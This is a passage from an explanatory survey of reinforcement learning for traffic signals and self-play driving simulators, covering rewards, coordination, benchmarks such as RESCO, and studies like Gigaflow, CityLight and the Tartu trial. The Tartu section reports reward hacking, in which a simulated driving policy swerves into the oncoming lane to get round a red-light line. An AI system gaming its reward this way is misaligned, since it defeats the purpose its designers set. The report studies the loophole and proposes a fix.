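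Designers choose among three main kinds of action. The most flexible lets the signal choose any phase next. The second keeps the phases in a fixed order and lets the signal decide every few seconds whether to extend the green or move on. In the third, the signal adjusts the length of each green from one cycle to the next. In all three, the policy does not control the yellow light or the all-red period, which together last three to six seconds. Designers usually also set a minimum green so that pedestrians have time to cross.

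Kwesiga and colleagues use the first kind, with up to eight pairs of movements to choose from, as on real American controllers. If a choice would end a green light before its minimum time or break the controller's rules on sequence, the program reduces that choice's probability to practically zero before the policy chooses, so the policy doesn't have to learn these rules by breaking them.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, prefer the third kind, because drivers expect the phases to come in a fixed order. At each turn, their signal lengthens or shortens a green by 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds, within fixed limits. The small steps keep timings steady in light traffic, and the large ones deal with sudden queues. In off-peak traffic, the average trip took 124 seconds with these steps, compared with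 129 under a fixed plan. When the researchers changed only the step sizes, using even steps of two seconds up to the same maximum of eight, the average trip rose to 158 seconds.

### Rewards and their formulas

Four rewards are common, and each is simple to calculate in a simulator.

| Reward | Formula | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | r = −Σ q | q is the number of stopped cars on each incoming lane |
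| Waiting time | r = −(W_now − W_before) | W is the total time that cars now on the approaches have spent waiting |
| Pressure | r = −\|Q_in − Q_out\| | Q_in and Q_out are the total queues before and after the junction |
| Delay | r = −Σ d / d_max | d is each car's delay at this junction and d_max is the largest expected delay |

At the crossroads above, 26 cars are waiting and 16 are queued on the roads ahead. If no new cars arrive, a north–south green leaves 23 waiting and raises the queues ahead from 16 to 19, so the queue reward is −23 and the pressure reward is −4. An east–west green leaves 17 waiting. The nine cars it releases are still moving on nearly empty roads, so the queues ahead stay at 16 and the rewards are −17 and −1, both higher than for north–south.

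The rewards can also lead to different choices. Suppose one car has waited 120 seconds on a side street and five cars have waited ten seconds each on the main road. The queue reward is higher for releasing the five. The waiting-time reward is higher for releasing the single car, because that takes 120 seconds off the total, while releasing the five takes off only 50.

Small details of a formula can favour one road over another. Kwesiga and colleagues leave out a car's delay at earlier junctions. If they included it, cars on the main road would arrive with delay from several signals already counted, and the policy would learn to neglect the side streets.

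The best reward for training may differ from the quantity the designers want to improve. *LightSim* (2026), which introduces a fast traffic simulator for research, compares several rewards. Training on pressure gave a total queue score of −16,762, compared with −25,099 for training on the queue itself and −41,435 for training on the number of cars served. This may be because some rewards respond sooner to a change of phase and are therefore easier to learn from. A later section discusses whether any of these rewards matches what residents want.

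### Coordinating the signals on one road

The simplest way to train several signals is to let each learn independently and treat the others as part of the traffic, but each signal's surroundings then keep changing as its neighbours learn. Huang and colleagues measured how much a central evaluator helps with this problem. They modelled a road in Taoyuan, Taiwan, with five closely spaced signals in Vissim, a commercial simulator that many traffic engineers use. Each signal's policy received only observations from that signal and the adjacent ones.

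The signals were trained only on morning peak traffic, about 4,800 cars an hour, and tested on both that and late-evening traffic, about 1,800 cars an hour. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

| Controller | Morning peak | Late evening |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan with a green wave | 383.9 | 129.2 |
| Max-pressure | 265.8 | 126.6 |
| Learned, constant turning shares | 249.5 | 130.3 |
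| Learned, varied turning shares | 230.6 | 124.4 |
| Learned, varied turning shares, no central evaluator | 298.4 | 134.2 |

Without the central evaluator, the learned signals were slower than max-pressure in both periods. Varying the training traffic also mattered. If the same share of cars turns left in every training run, a signal can do well by learning a fixed timetable and not using its detectors. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues multiplied each turning share by a random factor at the start of every run, then rescaled the shares to total 100 per cent. A split of 20 per cent left, 60 straight and 20 right might become 24, 54 and 22. Signals trained without this variation did better than both conventional methods at the peak but worse than both in the evening.

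The best version's average travel time was 13 per cent below max-pressure's at the peak but less than 2 per cent below it in the evening. Max-pressure's average waiting time at the peak (286 seconds) exceeds its average travel time (266 seconds), so the two averages cannot cover the same cars over the same stretch of road. The travel times may leave out cars queuing to enter the model. By waiting time, the signals trained on constant turning shares did better at the peak (215 seconds) than those trained on varied ones (231 seconds).

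Kwesiga and colleagues also used Vissim and a central evaluator, for seven junctions on North Avenue in Atlanta. Their baseline is unusually realistic because they loaded the city's timing plans into an emulator of the junctions' controllers and adjusted the simulated drivers to match the speeds and gaps between cars in drone footage. In the afternoon peak, the learned signals shortened trips along the avenue by 2 per cent in the direction the existing plan favours and by 24 per cent in the other. Delays on the cross streets also fell. The learned signals still outperformed the existing plan when the researchers raised traffic by 5 per cent or lowered it by 10 per cent.

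This pattern makes sense because a conventional plan usually gives one direction a good green wave at the expense of the other. However, the comparison favours the learned signals in two ways. Engineers had designed the existing plan for a typical day, but the test used counts from a single day in April 2023, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The learned signals also received a full count of the cars on every approach, so some of the gain may come from better information rather than learning.

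Training took about 60 hours, mostly because Vissim is slow. Junctions with up to four phases settled within 150 simulated hours, but the one with eight phases needed more than 500. Varied traffic also lengthens training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a single junction needed about 500 simulated hours to settle with one demand pattern and 1,250 with several.

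Before central evaluators became common, researchers had tried other ways of accounting for neighbouring signals. A group at the University of Toronto published one of these, MARLIN-ATSC, in 2013 and tested it on a simulation of the city's downtown. Each signal learns in pairs with the signals next to it. It keeps a running estimate of how likely each neighbour is to take each action in a given situation, and it learns a value for each combination of its own action and the neighbour's. It then picks the action with the highest expected value given these estimates. If a neighbour's behaviour changes, the signal can update its estimate of that neighbour's actions without relearning everything else.

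The 2019 paper on large-scale signal control from the previous section used neural networks for a similar purpose. Each signal receives its neighbours' observations and a summary of their current policies, and part of its reward depends on how well those neighbours do. A later version, FMA2C, adds a manager for each region to set goals for the signals there. Each signal has its own policy in both versions and in MARLIN-ATSC. The Atlanta signals also have separate policies, although all seven networks have the same design. None of these systems therefore uses self-play, even in the broad sense.

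### One policy for a whole city

Giving each signal its own network becomes impractical in a city with thousands of signals, because memory use grows with every junction. Parameter sharing avoids this by having the signals use the same network. It also makes the training self-play in the broad sense, since the network learns alongside copies of itself, though there is still no opponent.

Two early systems built on max-pressure. According to *VLALight* (2026), PressLight (2019) derives both its observation and its reward from pressure and learns when to change the lights. MPLight (2020) applied the same idea using a single neural network shared by every signal. Rewarding low pressure discourages a signal from sending cars into a full road, so its choices partly reflect conditions at neighbouring signals, even though it doesn't observe them directly. MPLight also treats a junction and its mirror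 image as the same problem, so it has less to learn. Its developers reported travel times up to 19.2 per cent shorter than PressLight's and ran it on a Manhattan road network with 2,510 signals.

Manhattan is an easy place to share a policy because its junctions are so alike. In an irregular city, "phase 2" might mean a left turn at one junction and straight ahead at the next, and a shared network receives contradictory lessons. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *CityLight*, solve this by listing the phases in the same order everywhere, starting with the left turn from the main road. Each signal observes the queue for each phase, which phase is green and how many lanes feed each phase. It also receives its neighbours' observations, along with how their roads line up with its own, how far away they are and how many lanes connect them. Its reward combines its own result with its neighbours':

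r = r_own + α × (average r of the adjacent junctions)

The basic reward r_own depends on queue length, and the designers choose α to set how much the neighbours count. Zeng and colleagues used a fast simulator called MOSS to test the system on an hour of rush-hour traffic based on records of real trips. The table gives average travel times in seconds for three of their five networks.

| Controller | Chaoyang, 97 junctions | Jinan, 3,930 junctions | Beijing, 13,952 junctions |
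|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 826.7 | 1,605.2 | 1,133.5 |
| Max-pressure | 1,776.1 | 2,051.7 | 1,566.7 |
| Adjusted max-pressure | 785.3 | 1,601.8 | 1,090.3 |
| MPLight | 888.2 | 1,633.0 | 1,145.9 |
| CityLight | 599.5 | 1,553.6 | 1,030.1 |

CityLight was the fastest in all three areas. It beat the best simple rule by 24 per cent in Chaoyang, a district of Beijing, but by only 3 and 6 per cent in the two whole cities. MPLight was slower than a fixed plan in all three areas. Zeng and colleagues also ran four earlier shared policies at city scale. All four were slower than the fixed plan in Jinan, and three were slower in Beijing.

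The researchers also found that signals sharing one policy across all junction types served between 0.6 and 5.2 per cent more cars than signals with a separate policy for each type. Splitting Jinan or Beijing into regions with their own policies also made the results worse. Removing the neighbours' share of the reward mattered less and reduced the number of cars served by only 1.3 per cent. A policy trained in Jinan averaged 1,070.5 seconds when the researchers used it in Beijing without further training, which beat every simple rule there. The policy had evidently learned something general about junctions, at least as MOSS simulates them.

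### Training signals against an adversary

Signals that share a policy don't compete with each other, but researchers can give them an opponent by training a second program to make traffic difficult. Pei and colleagues did this in SUMO, a widely used open-source simulator, for a three-by-three grid of signals with distances between junctions taken from central Athens. The signals shared one policy and one team reward, and first trained on a single pattern in which traffic entered evenly from all sides.

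The researchers then froze that policy and trained an adversary against it. Every ten minutes, the adversary receives the average speed and density of traffic at each junction and chooses a mixture of eight demand patterns:

λ_mix = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + w₈λ₈, where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1

Each λ lists how many cars enter the grid and where. One pattern came from recorded Athens traffic, and the researchers made up the other seven. The adversary's reward is the total time cars spend waiting, so it learns which mixtures the signals handle worst. Finally, the researchers froze the adversary and trained the signals again on the traffic it chose.

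Compared with the original policy, the retrained one shortened queues by up to 51 per cent and raised speeds by up to 38 per cent in the worst cases. It also did better in all eight patterns and on a different network. However, the original policy had trained on only one pattern, so the gains could come from the adversary, the more varied traffic, or both. The Taoyuan results suggest that varied traffic alone can help considerably.

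Of these methods, this one is the closest to AlphaZero's training games, but it isn't self-play in the narrow sense because the adversary chooses traffic and the signals choose phases, so neither plays a copy of itself. Each side also took only one turn. After the signals changed, the mixtures the adversary had chosen might no longer have been the hardest, and checking would require training the adversary again. Even if the two sides alternated until neither could improve, the result would protect only against mixtures of those eight patterns, which don't include events such as a burst water main closing a road.

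*HALO* (2025) describes a milder contest. A policy for the whole network sets targets slightly beyond what the signals currently achieve, and each signal receives a penalty for falling short. The targets rise as the signals improve, which keeps the task suitably difficult, as an equal opponent does in Go. Unlike an opponent, though, the policy does not gain from worse traffic.

### Learned signals against simple rules

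The RESCO benchmark has tested the claims for coordinated learning most directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), Ault and Sharon noted that the developers of several systems had each claimed the best results without a common test, often using road networks they had made themselves. Ault and Sharon rebuilt the leading methods and ran them in SUMO on models of Cologne and Ingolstadt that traffic researchers had already checked against real demand. For each city, they tested the methods on a single junction, a main road and a district.

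On artificial grids like those in the original papers, the coordinated methods did about as well as their developers had claimed. MPLight beat max-pressure by 11 per cent, and FMA2C beat a rule that serves the longest queue by 20 per cent. On the German networks, signals that learned independently usually did better than either. On the main road in Cologne, average delay was 24 seconds with independent learners, 25 with FMA2C and 84 with MPLight. In the Ingolstadt district, the delays were 60, 90 and 78 seconds respectively. Ault and Sharon suspect that MPLight struggled because one set of weights had to control very different junctions, a problem that CityLight later addressed.

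These figures come from each method's best training run, so they can hide serious instability. MPLight reached its 78 seconds in Ingolstadt at the 64th run, then got worse and ended above 200 seconds, which is the result a city would have got if it had installed the final policy.

Independent learners did badly in the Taoyuan study, which seems to contradict RESCO. But RESCO's coordinated systems relied on pressure or on regional managers, and neither had a central evaluator like the one in the Taoyuan study. RESCO's independent learners also received more detailed observations than MPLight did. Together, the results suggest that coordination can help on real road layouts, but that some popular ways of achieving it do not.

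RESCO is less useful for judging whether learning beats a well-tuned simple rule. Ault and Sharon included fixed plans, max-pressure and the longest-queue rule for reference, but their conclusions compare the learning methods with one another. The fixed plans also came with the city models, so nobody had tuned them for the test.

Other tests have had mixed results. *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* (2020) noted that earlier learning methods had failed to beat max-pressure. In one scenario in *A Methodology for the Development of RL-Based Adaptive Traffic Signal Controllers* (2021), a learned controller matched an actuated signal but lost to max-pressure. In another, it produced shorter travel times than both but longer waiting times. The newer systems in Taoyuan and Beijing beat max-pressure by margins ranging from under 2 to 24 per cent, while several older or less carefully trained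 systems lost to simple rules on the same roads.

How a learned controller compares with max-pressure, a simple rule, depends heavily on how well the researchers set up the rule. In Beijing, ordinary max-pressure served 15,563 cars in the hour and an adjusted version served 64,613. Comparing a learned controller only with the ordinary version would have made it look four times as good relative to max-pressure. In *LightSim*, max-pressure with a minimum green of five seconds did worse than a fixed plan at a single junction, and a learned controller beat both easily. The short minimum green is probably part of the explanation. If yellow and all-red take another five seconds, a signal that switches at every opportunity spends half its time on these changes. On a main road, however, max-pressure came first among the conventional controllers that the researchers ran in both LightSim and SUMO.

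Fixed plans can be just as weak. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) uses one that gives every phase 30 seconds, with no green wave. The full cycle on its grid network lasts four minutes, so a driver who just misses a green waits three and a half minutes for the next. Beating such a plan is little evidence that a learned controller is good. The study also includes max-pressure, a common reference because it needs little computing or sensing and, in theory, maximises the traffic a network can handle. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* uses a stronger baseline, an actuated signal whose timings the researchers re-optimised for each traffic pattern in the test.

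Designers can also combine the two approaches. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes systems such as MPLight, where pressure only informs a learned policy, from those that choose signals by the max-pressure rule and use learning to adjust parts of it. In a 2026 system by Zhu and Tan, for example, learning changes how the controller weighs several kinds of pressure but preserves the rule's mathematical guarantee that queues stay stable. Keeping the rule gives the learner less freedom to find a better policy, but it limits how badly the signals can perform in traffic that the simulator never produced.

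## How simulated drivers learn by self-play

Unlike a city's signals, a car shares the road with others that have their own destinations and run different software or none. Several groups have nevertheless trained driving policies mainly or entirely by having each one drive among copies of itself. The best-known system is Gigaflow, from researchers at Apple, who trained its policy without any recordings of human driving (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*).

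### A fast simulator and one policy for all road users

Gigaflow's simulator represents a street as a set of shapes, such as lanes, road edges, stop lines and a rectangle for each vehicle. It produces no images, so each step takes so little computation that eight graphics processors (GPUs) can run 38,400 separate worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The maps are eight artificial towns from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 136 km of lanes in total. The program stretches, skews and mirrors them to make 128 versions.

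Training then works as follows.

1. The program places the agents at random on a map and gives each a random destination, with up to three waypoints on the way.
2. It draws a size, a set of handling characteristics and a set of reward weights for each agent.
3. Every 0.3 simulated seconds, each agent observes its own state, the road around it, and the position, speed and size of up to 20 of the nearest road users. It can't observe where the others are going or what their reward weights are.
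4. The shared policy chooses one of 12 actions for each agent. Each action combines one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three changes in sideways acceleration.
5. PPO, the training method described earlier, updates the network from the agents' experience, and the next round starts with the new weights.

The same network controls cars, lorries, bicycles and pedestrians, which differ only in their dimensions, handling and reward weights. This is self-play in the broad sense, although the agents do compete for road space.

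The network learns very little from most moments of driving. When a car follows an empty lane, the value function already predicts the outcome almost exactly, so the advantage that PPO computes is close to zero. Gigaflow discards moments whose advantage is below 1 per cent of the recent maximum, which removes about 80 per cent of the data. This raised the training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps a second. In a smaller test, a policy trained without the filter also levelled off at a much lower score on one set of CARLA routes.

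### Reward weights as an input

An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a waypoint or its destination, and small amounts for keeping to its lane and moving forward. It loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a stop line on red, reversing and harsh acceleration. The collision penalty, for example, is

R = −(α + 0.1v)

where v is the agent's speed in metres per second and α is a weight that the program draws at random between 0 and 3. In a collision at 10 metres per second, an agent with α = 0 loses 1, as much as it earns at one waypoint. An agent with α = 3 loses 4, so it has a much stronger reason to brake. The weight for red lights also varies, between 0 and 1, and agents at the low end tend to drive through them when this saves time.

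Each agent receives its own weights as part of its observation, so the network can learn many styles of driving instead of an average one. Engineers can later make it cautious by setting the weights, without further training. The random weights also make the traffic less predictable. A cautious agent has to cope with reckless ones without knowing in advance which they are. Up to 5 per cent of the agents also occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent sometimes brake hard for no reason.

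Training without human recordings still requires much human judgement. For example, the discount rate makes rewards worth less to an agent the later they come, so running a long red light can be worth more than waiting. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds during training. The trained agents still waited at longer lights, which the researchers attribute to a policy that reacts only to what it currently observes.

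### Gigaflow's results

A full training run covers a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion km, and takes less than ten days. The researchers estimate that computing costs about $5 per million km, or roughly $8,000 for the full run. The agents needed much of that distance to learn difficult manoeuvres. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a multi-lane road. After a billion steps, the cars avoided hitting each other, but only those on the right got through. After ten billion, cars in the leftmost lane sometimes got through, and after a hundred billion, every car did so reliably.

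Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three public benchmarks. On three sets of CARLA routes it scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100, compared with 90, 94 and 83 for the best earlier programs. On nuPlan, which uses scenes from four real cities, it scored 93.8 compared with 92.2. Waymax starts from scenes recorded on American streets by cars from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, or about 0.4 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent for the best earlier result. The researchers watched all 187 recordings and considered five collisions avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a benchmark car swerved into the policy's car or the two already overlapped at the start.

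In these tests, the other cars in nuPlan and Waymax start where real cars were, but their speed is set by versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that depends mainly on the gap to the car in front. Waymax's cars also follow the paths that people drove. The paper therefore overstates the tests when it describes them as driving amid human drivers. The results show that the policy can handle realistic streets and a kind of driver absent from its training, but not how people would respond to it.

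In a separate Gigaflow test, 50 copies of the policy shared the road with no outside drivers. The researchers set every copy's weights for cautious driving, removed the random variation in handling, restored regular traffic lights, and made vehicles seem 10 cm larger on each side to add a safety margin. An agent averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before it hit something or left the road.

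For comparison, the paper gives about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers and 24,800 km per crash of any kind in a San Francisco study. But those drivers shared the road with people who drove differently, while each Gigaflow car met only cars that drove the way it did, as happened in each firm's simulator in the earlier two-car game.

### A trial on the map of Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes. Their group at the University of Tartu eventually wants to run a self-play policy in a real car in the city. They used PufferDrive, an open-source simulator that also represents traffic as shapes.

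Each training episode takes place in a square 200 metres across and lasts 20 to 40 seconds. The shared policy controls 32 vehicles among up to 48 stationary vehicles and some pedestrians, who follow fixed paths and do not react to traffic. As in Gigaflow, each vehicle has its own random reward weights, which the policy receives as an input.

The researchers also varied how strongly each vehicle responds to steering and acceleration, and hid these values from the policy. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little for its vehicles.

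The two networks each have about 600,000 weights, a tenth of Gigaflow's total. The first, Deep Sets, condenses the surrounding objects into a fixed-length summary and has a memory of earlier moments. The second, a Transformer, compares all surrounding objects with one another but uses only the present moment. Each trained for eight to ten days on a single GPU. In that time, Deep Sets collected 630 years of driving experience and the slower Transformer collected 57 years.

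| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA test routes, score out of 100 | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

Gigaflow had several advantages in this comparison. It had trained for 9,500 simulated years and on versions of CARLA's maps, which the Tartu policies had not trained on. The gap is still too large to ignore, and Sisask and colleagues looked for its causes by watching recordings of the failures.

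In CARLA, the Transformer collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. It lost points mostly by breaking traffic rules, taking wrong turns and getting stuck. In one typical case, it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both braked in time but then stayed stopped.

### How the reward led to the violations

The researchers inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. About 84 per cent occurred because the definition of a violation differs between the two simulators. In the Tartu simulator, a car breaks the rule if it touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that crossed the line earlier but had not fully entered the junction when the light changed.

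The other 16 per cent, about 18 cases, were reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction. The policy had learned to steer into the oncoming lane, go round the end of the line and enter the junction on red.

The reward penalizes this detour only lightly. With the weights that the researchers used for testing, the penalty is 1 for crossing a red line and about 0.025 for each tenth of a second spent driving against a lane's direction. If the program scores the car's direction against the oncoming lane throughout, a one-second detour adds a penalty of about 0.25, a quarter of the penalty for crossing the line.

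Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red, which would close this loophole. They also note that Gigaflow ran very few red lights, even though its rule was, as far as they know, very similar. A policy can therefore behave well even if its reward has a loophole.

To find out which car gives way, the researchers set up 63 scenes in which one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. The two would have collided if neither had changed speed. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the scenes, although it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene.

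The stop line had so little effect because crossing one never changes the policy's reward, although the policy can observe stop lines. The researchers left out a penalty because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, where a car may continue if the road is clear. They would prefer to reward yielding, but have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded.

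If the reward doesn't include respecting priority, a car only has to avoid a collision, and the other car has the same goal and the same policy. Any shared habit about who goes first will then work, including one based on speed or the shape of the junction. The two-car game had the same problem, but here human drivers already have a legal rule about who goes first, which the learned habit may not match.

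Some of the other cars in training were less cooperative because they had very low collision weights. In the last tenth of training, 49 per cent of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a weight below 0.1, although only about 19 per cent of random pairs would include such a vehicle. Meeting reckless drivers can teach a policy to keep its distance but not which road has priority, because the reckless drivers used the same network and had no reason to respect stop lines either. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

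The policy treated pedestrians inconsistently for similar reasons. The car stopped in 39 per cent of the 64 scenes where a person was waiting at a crosswalk. When the researchers made the same pedestrians walk across, it stopped before the crosswalk in 14 per cent of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and drove in front in 15 per cent. A person standing at the kerb isn't in the car's way, and the reward includes nothing for letting someone cross. Driving close behind a walking pedestrian is also fairly safe in this simulator, because its pedestrians, unlike real ones, never hesitate or turn back.

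The policy learned some conventions that no single reward term specifies. The researchers started a car in the wrong lane before a turn 128 times, and it changed lanes before turning in all but one case. Turning from the correct lane helps a car reach its waypoint without cutting across others, so the reward favours this convention. Results at stop signs were mixed. Of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, 62 per cent occurred when the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24 per cent the car yielded but stopped in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14 per cent it created a dangerous situation.

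### Adding a little human driving

One remedy is to write more traffic rules into the reward, but each rule needs its own formula and weight. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call this approach labour-intensive and brittle, and count nine individually tuned reward terms in Gigaflow. Their own reward is +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. This reward alone would allow a car to arrive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, so they use a small number of recordings from Waymo's vehicles to discourage such driving.

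They first train a network called the anchor to imitate the recorded drivers. The driving policy then learns by self-play from random weights, and the program adjusts it to reduce

L = L_PPO + λ × Σ τ(a) log(τ(a) / π(a))

L_PPO is the ordinary training loss, and λ sets how much the human recordings count. The sum is over the possible actions, where τ(a) is the probability that the anchor takes action a and π(a) is the probability that the policy does. This sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

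Suppose the anchor would brake with probability 0.8 at a junction and keep its speed with probability 0.2. If the policy brakes half the time, the sum is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. If it brakes only one time in ten, the sum rises to about 1.36. The program computes this penalty in the situations the policy reaches during self-play, so the anchor also influences the policy in situations missing from the recordings.

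Cornelisse and colleagues then placed each policy in recorded scenes held back from training. The policy drove one car while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The replayed cars cannot brake for the policy and sometimes hit it from behind, so the researchers counted at-fault collisions separately.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without incident |
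|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring self-play to thirty minutes of recordings cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The remaining collisions were also less severe, with 2 per cent changing a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23 per cent without the anchor. A leading imitation model that had learned from 52 days of human driving caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes.

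The human data also made the cars leave the road about twice as often. With 30 minutes of recordings, these extra departures cancelled out almost all of the improvement in the overall success rate. For people nearby, though, fewer and gentler collisions may be worth having a car occasionally clip the edge of the road.

The anchor also made the cars less hasty. They took 64 steps on average to finish their trips, compared with 38 for cars without an anchor. The researchers attribute the rush to discounting, which favours arriving as early as possible, while people are usually content to arrive on time. In the videos, the anchored cars also kept longer gaps and yielded more at junctions. A count of who gives way at stop lines, like the one in Tartu, would test the difference in yielding more directly.

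Replayed drivers are a limited substitute for people because they never respond. As a check, Cornelisse and colleagues trained other policies directly among the replays. These policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with replayed drivers, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of scenes with copies of themselves. A policy can therefore do very well in tests against replays by adapting to traffic that never reacts. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate of the anchored policies rose to 2.1 to 2.8 per cent, though some of those collisions were almost impossible to avoid.

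### A larger model of human drivers

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) guides self-play with a much more capable model of human driving. The researchers work at Applied Intuition, which develops software for self-driving vehicles, and at three universities. They mainly want to create realistic traffic for testing other driving programs, so the self-play policy controls the surrounding cars.

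The reference model learned from Waymo's recordings and observes the entire scene. For each road user, it assigns a probability to each of 200 short movements. The self-play policy observes only its own surroundings but chooses from the same 200 movements, so the program can compare the two sets of probabilities directly. As in the previous method, a KL penalty pulls the policy towards the human behaviour in the recordings.

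The researchers also tried rewarding each action according to the probability the reference model assigned to it. This helped little and made the traffic less varied. Human drivers often have several reasonable choices, and such a reward favours the most common one.

Plain self-play scored 0.710 on Waymo's measure of realism, SPACeR scored 0.741, and the best imitation model in the comparison scored 0.766. SPACeR reduced the average error relative to recorded human paths from 12.7 to 4.1 metres. Realism for pedestrians and cyclists rose from 0.648 to 0.729.

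The self-play policy also takes much less compute to run. It has about 65,000 weights, compared with 3.2 million in the best imitation model, and it simulated 212 scenes a second on one GPU, compared with 22.5 for the imitation models. The reference model is needed only for training, and even a poor one was useful. Training with a small version that scored 0.636 by itself produced a self-play policy that scored 0.732.

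A realism score mainly measures how closely a simulated driver matches a recording, not how well it drives. Chang and colleagues show a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and the simulated one lost points for continuing straight, though both choices were reasonable. A car can even gain points by repeating a collision that appears in the recording only because of sensor errors. In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, the imitation model scored higher for realism than the anchored self-play policy (0.755 compared with 0.725) but caused more collisions.

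### More varied roads and road users

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), some of whom also developed SPACeR, try to improve the simulated world without using human driving. They combine real road layouts from public datasets with CARLA's artificial towns and fill them with randomly generated situations, including construction zones, groups of crashed vehicles, parked cars and jaywalking pedestrians. Fixed rules control some of the moving road users, so a learner can't assume that everyone else on the road shares its habits, although it could still learn to exploit the rules.

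The simulator's reward also penalizes traffic violations, such as driving against the direction of a lane. Wu and colleagues report that the policies drove on the left in cities with left-hand traffic, without explicit instruction. The lane directions on the map may have provided much of the information needed to do this.

The TerraZero paper reports that its policy is the first fully learned one to rank first on both a standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, a set of rarer and more difficult interactions. It also reports that TerraZero's simulated traffic was more realistic than that of other methods that use no human demonstrations, and competitive with the strongest method that uses a reference model.

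TerraZero processes up to 2.8 million agent steps a second on eight GPUs. Wu and colleagues compare this with 530,000 for Gigaflow, but that figure matches Gigaflow's training speed without its filter for discarding uninformative moments. The Gigaflow paper gives 1.2 million with the filter, so TerraZero's advantage may be smaller than the comparison suggests.

Gigaflow's pedestrians are also a weak point, because they steer by the same formula as cars and are in effect very small vehicles. TerraZero gives pedestrians, cyclists, cars and lorries different rules of motion but controls them all with one policy. *SHRED* (2026) also gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards and ways of choosing destinations, and trains them together. Simulated pedestrians who learn could wait for a gap or change their minds, unlike those in the Tartu simulator. But they would learn with the simulated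 cars, so the two could still develop conventions that real pedestrians don't follow.

### From simulated shapes to public roads

A real car also has to work out what is around it from cameras and other sensors. The policies in Gigaflow and the Tartu study receive this information as numbers, and Sisask and colleagues assume it is perfect. They say they must add hidden objects and detection errors, among other things, to the simulation before their policy could work in practice.

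Training directly from camera images would make self-play much slower. According to Wu and colleagues, simulators that draw realistic scenes produce only tens of frames a second. One alternative is to learn to drive from shapes first and connect the policy to images afterwards. *SHRED* describes TerraTransfer, a system that matches a self-play policy with a vision network already trained to process images. The combined system drives using the vision network's output, again without demonstrations from expert drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest generating camera images during self-play, which they expect to become feasible as simulators and computers improve, though it would take much more computing power.

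None of these studies reports a self-play policy driving on a public road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked only in simulation and say that researchers should address the transfer to the physical world before anyone makes claims about it. Sisask and colleagues consider their collision and off-road rates too high for real traffic, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far their results would carry over. A company may also have tried such a policy on the road without publishing the results. Learned cruise control has run on a public motorway, in a 100-car test on Interstate 24 covered in the next sections, but its developers trained it as a single agent, without self-play.

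## Why a policy that works in the simulator can fail on the street

A policy trained in a simulator usually performs worse in real traffic, a loss researchers call the simulation-to-reality gap. Training itself causes part of this gap, because a learner adapts to whatever raises its reward and can come to depend on features that exist only in the simulator. *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2023) lists where a simulated junction can differ from a real one: the traffic volume, the drivers and their vehicles, the road geometry, and the sensors. Signal hardware is another source of error.

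### Demand and route choice

A simulator needs data on when each vehicle enters the network and where it is going. Engineers estimate this from traffic counts, which become outdated as shops and schools open or close. Some counts are also rough, such as those estimated from the number of passing Bluetooth devices.

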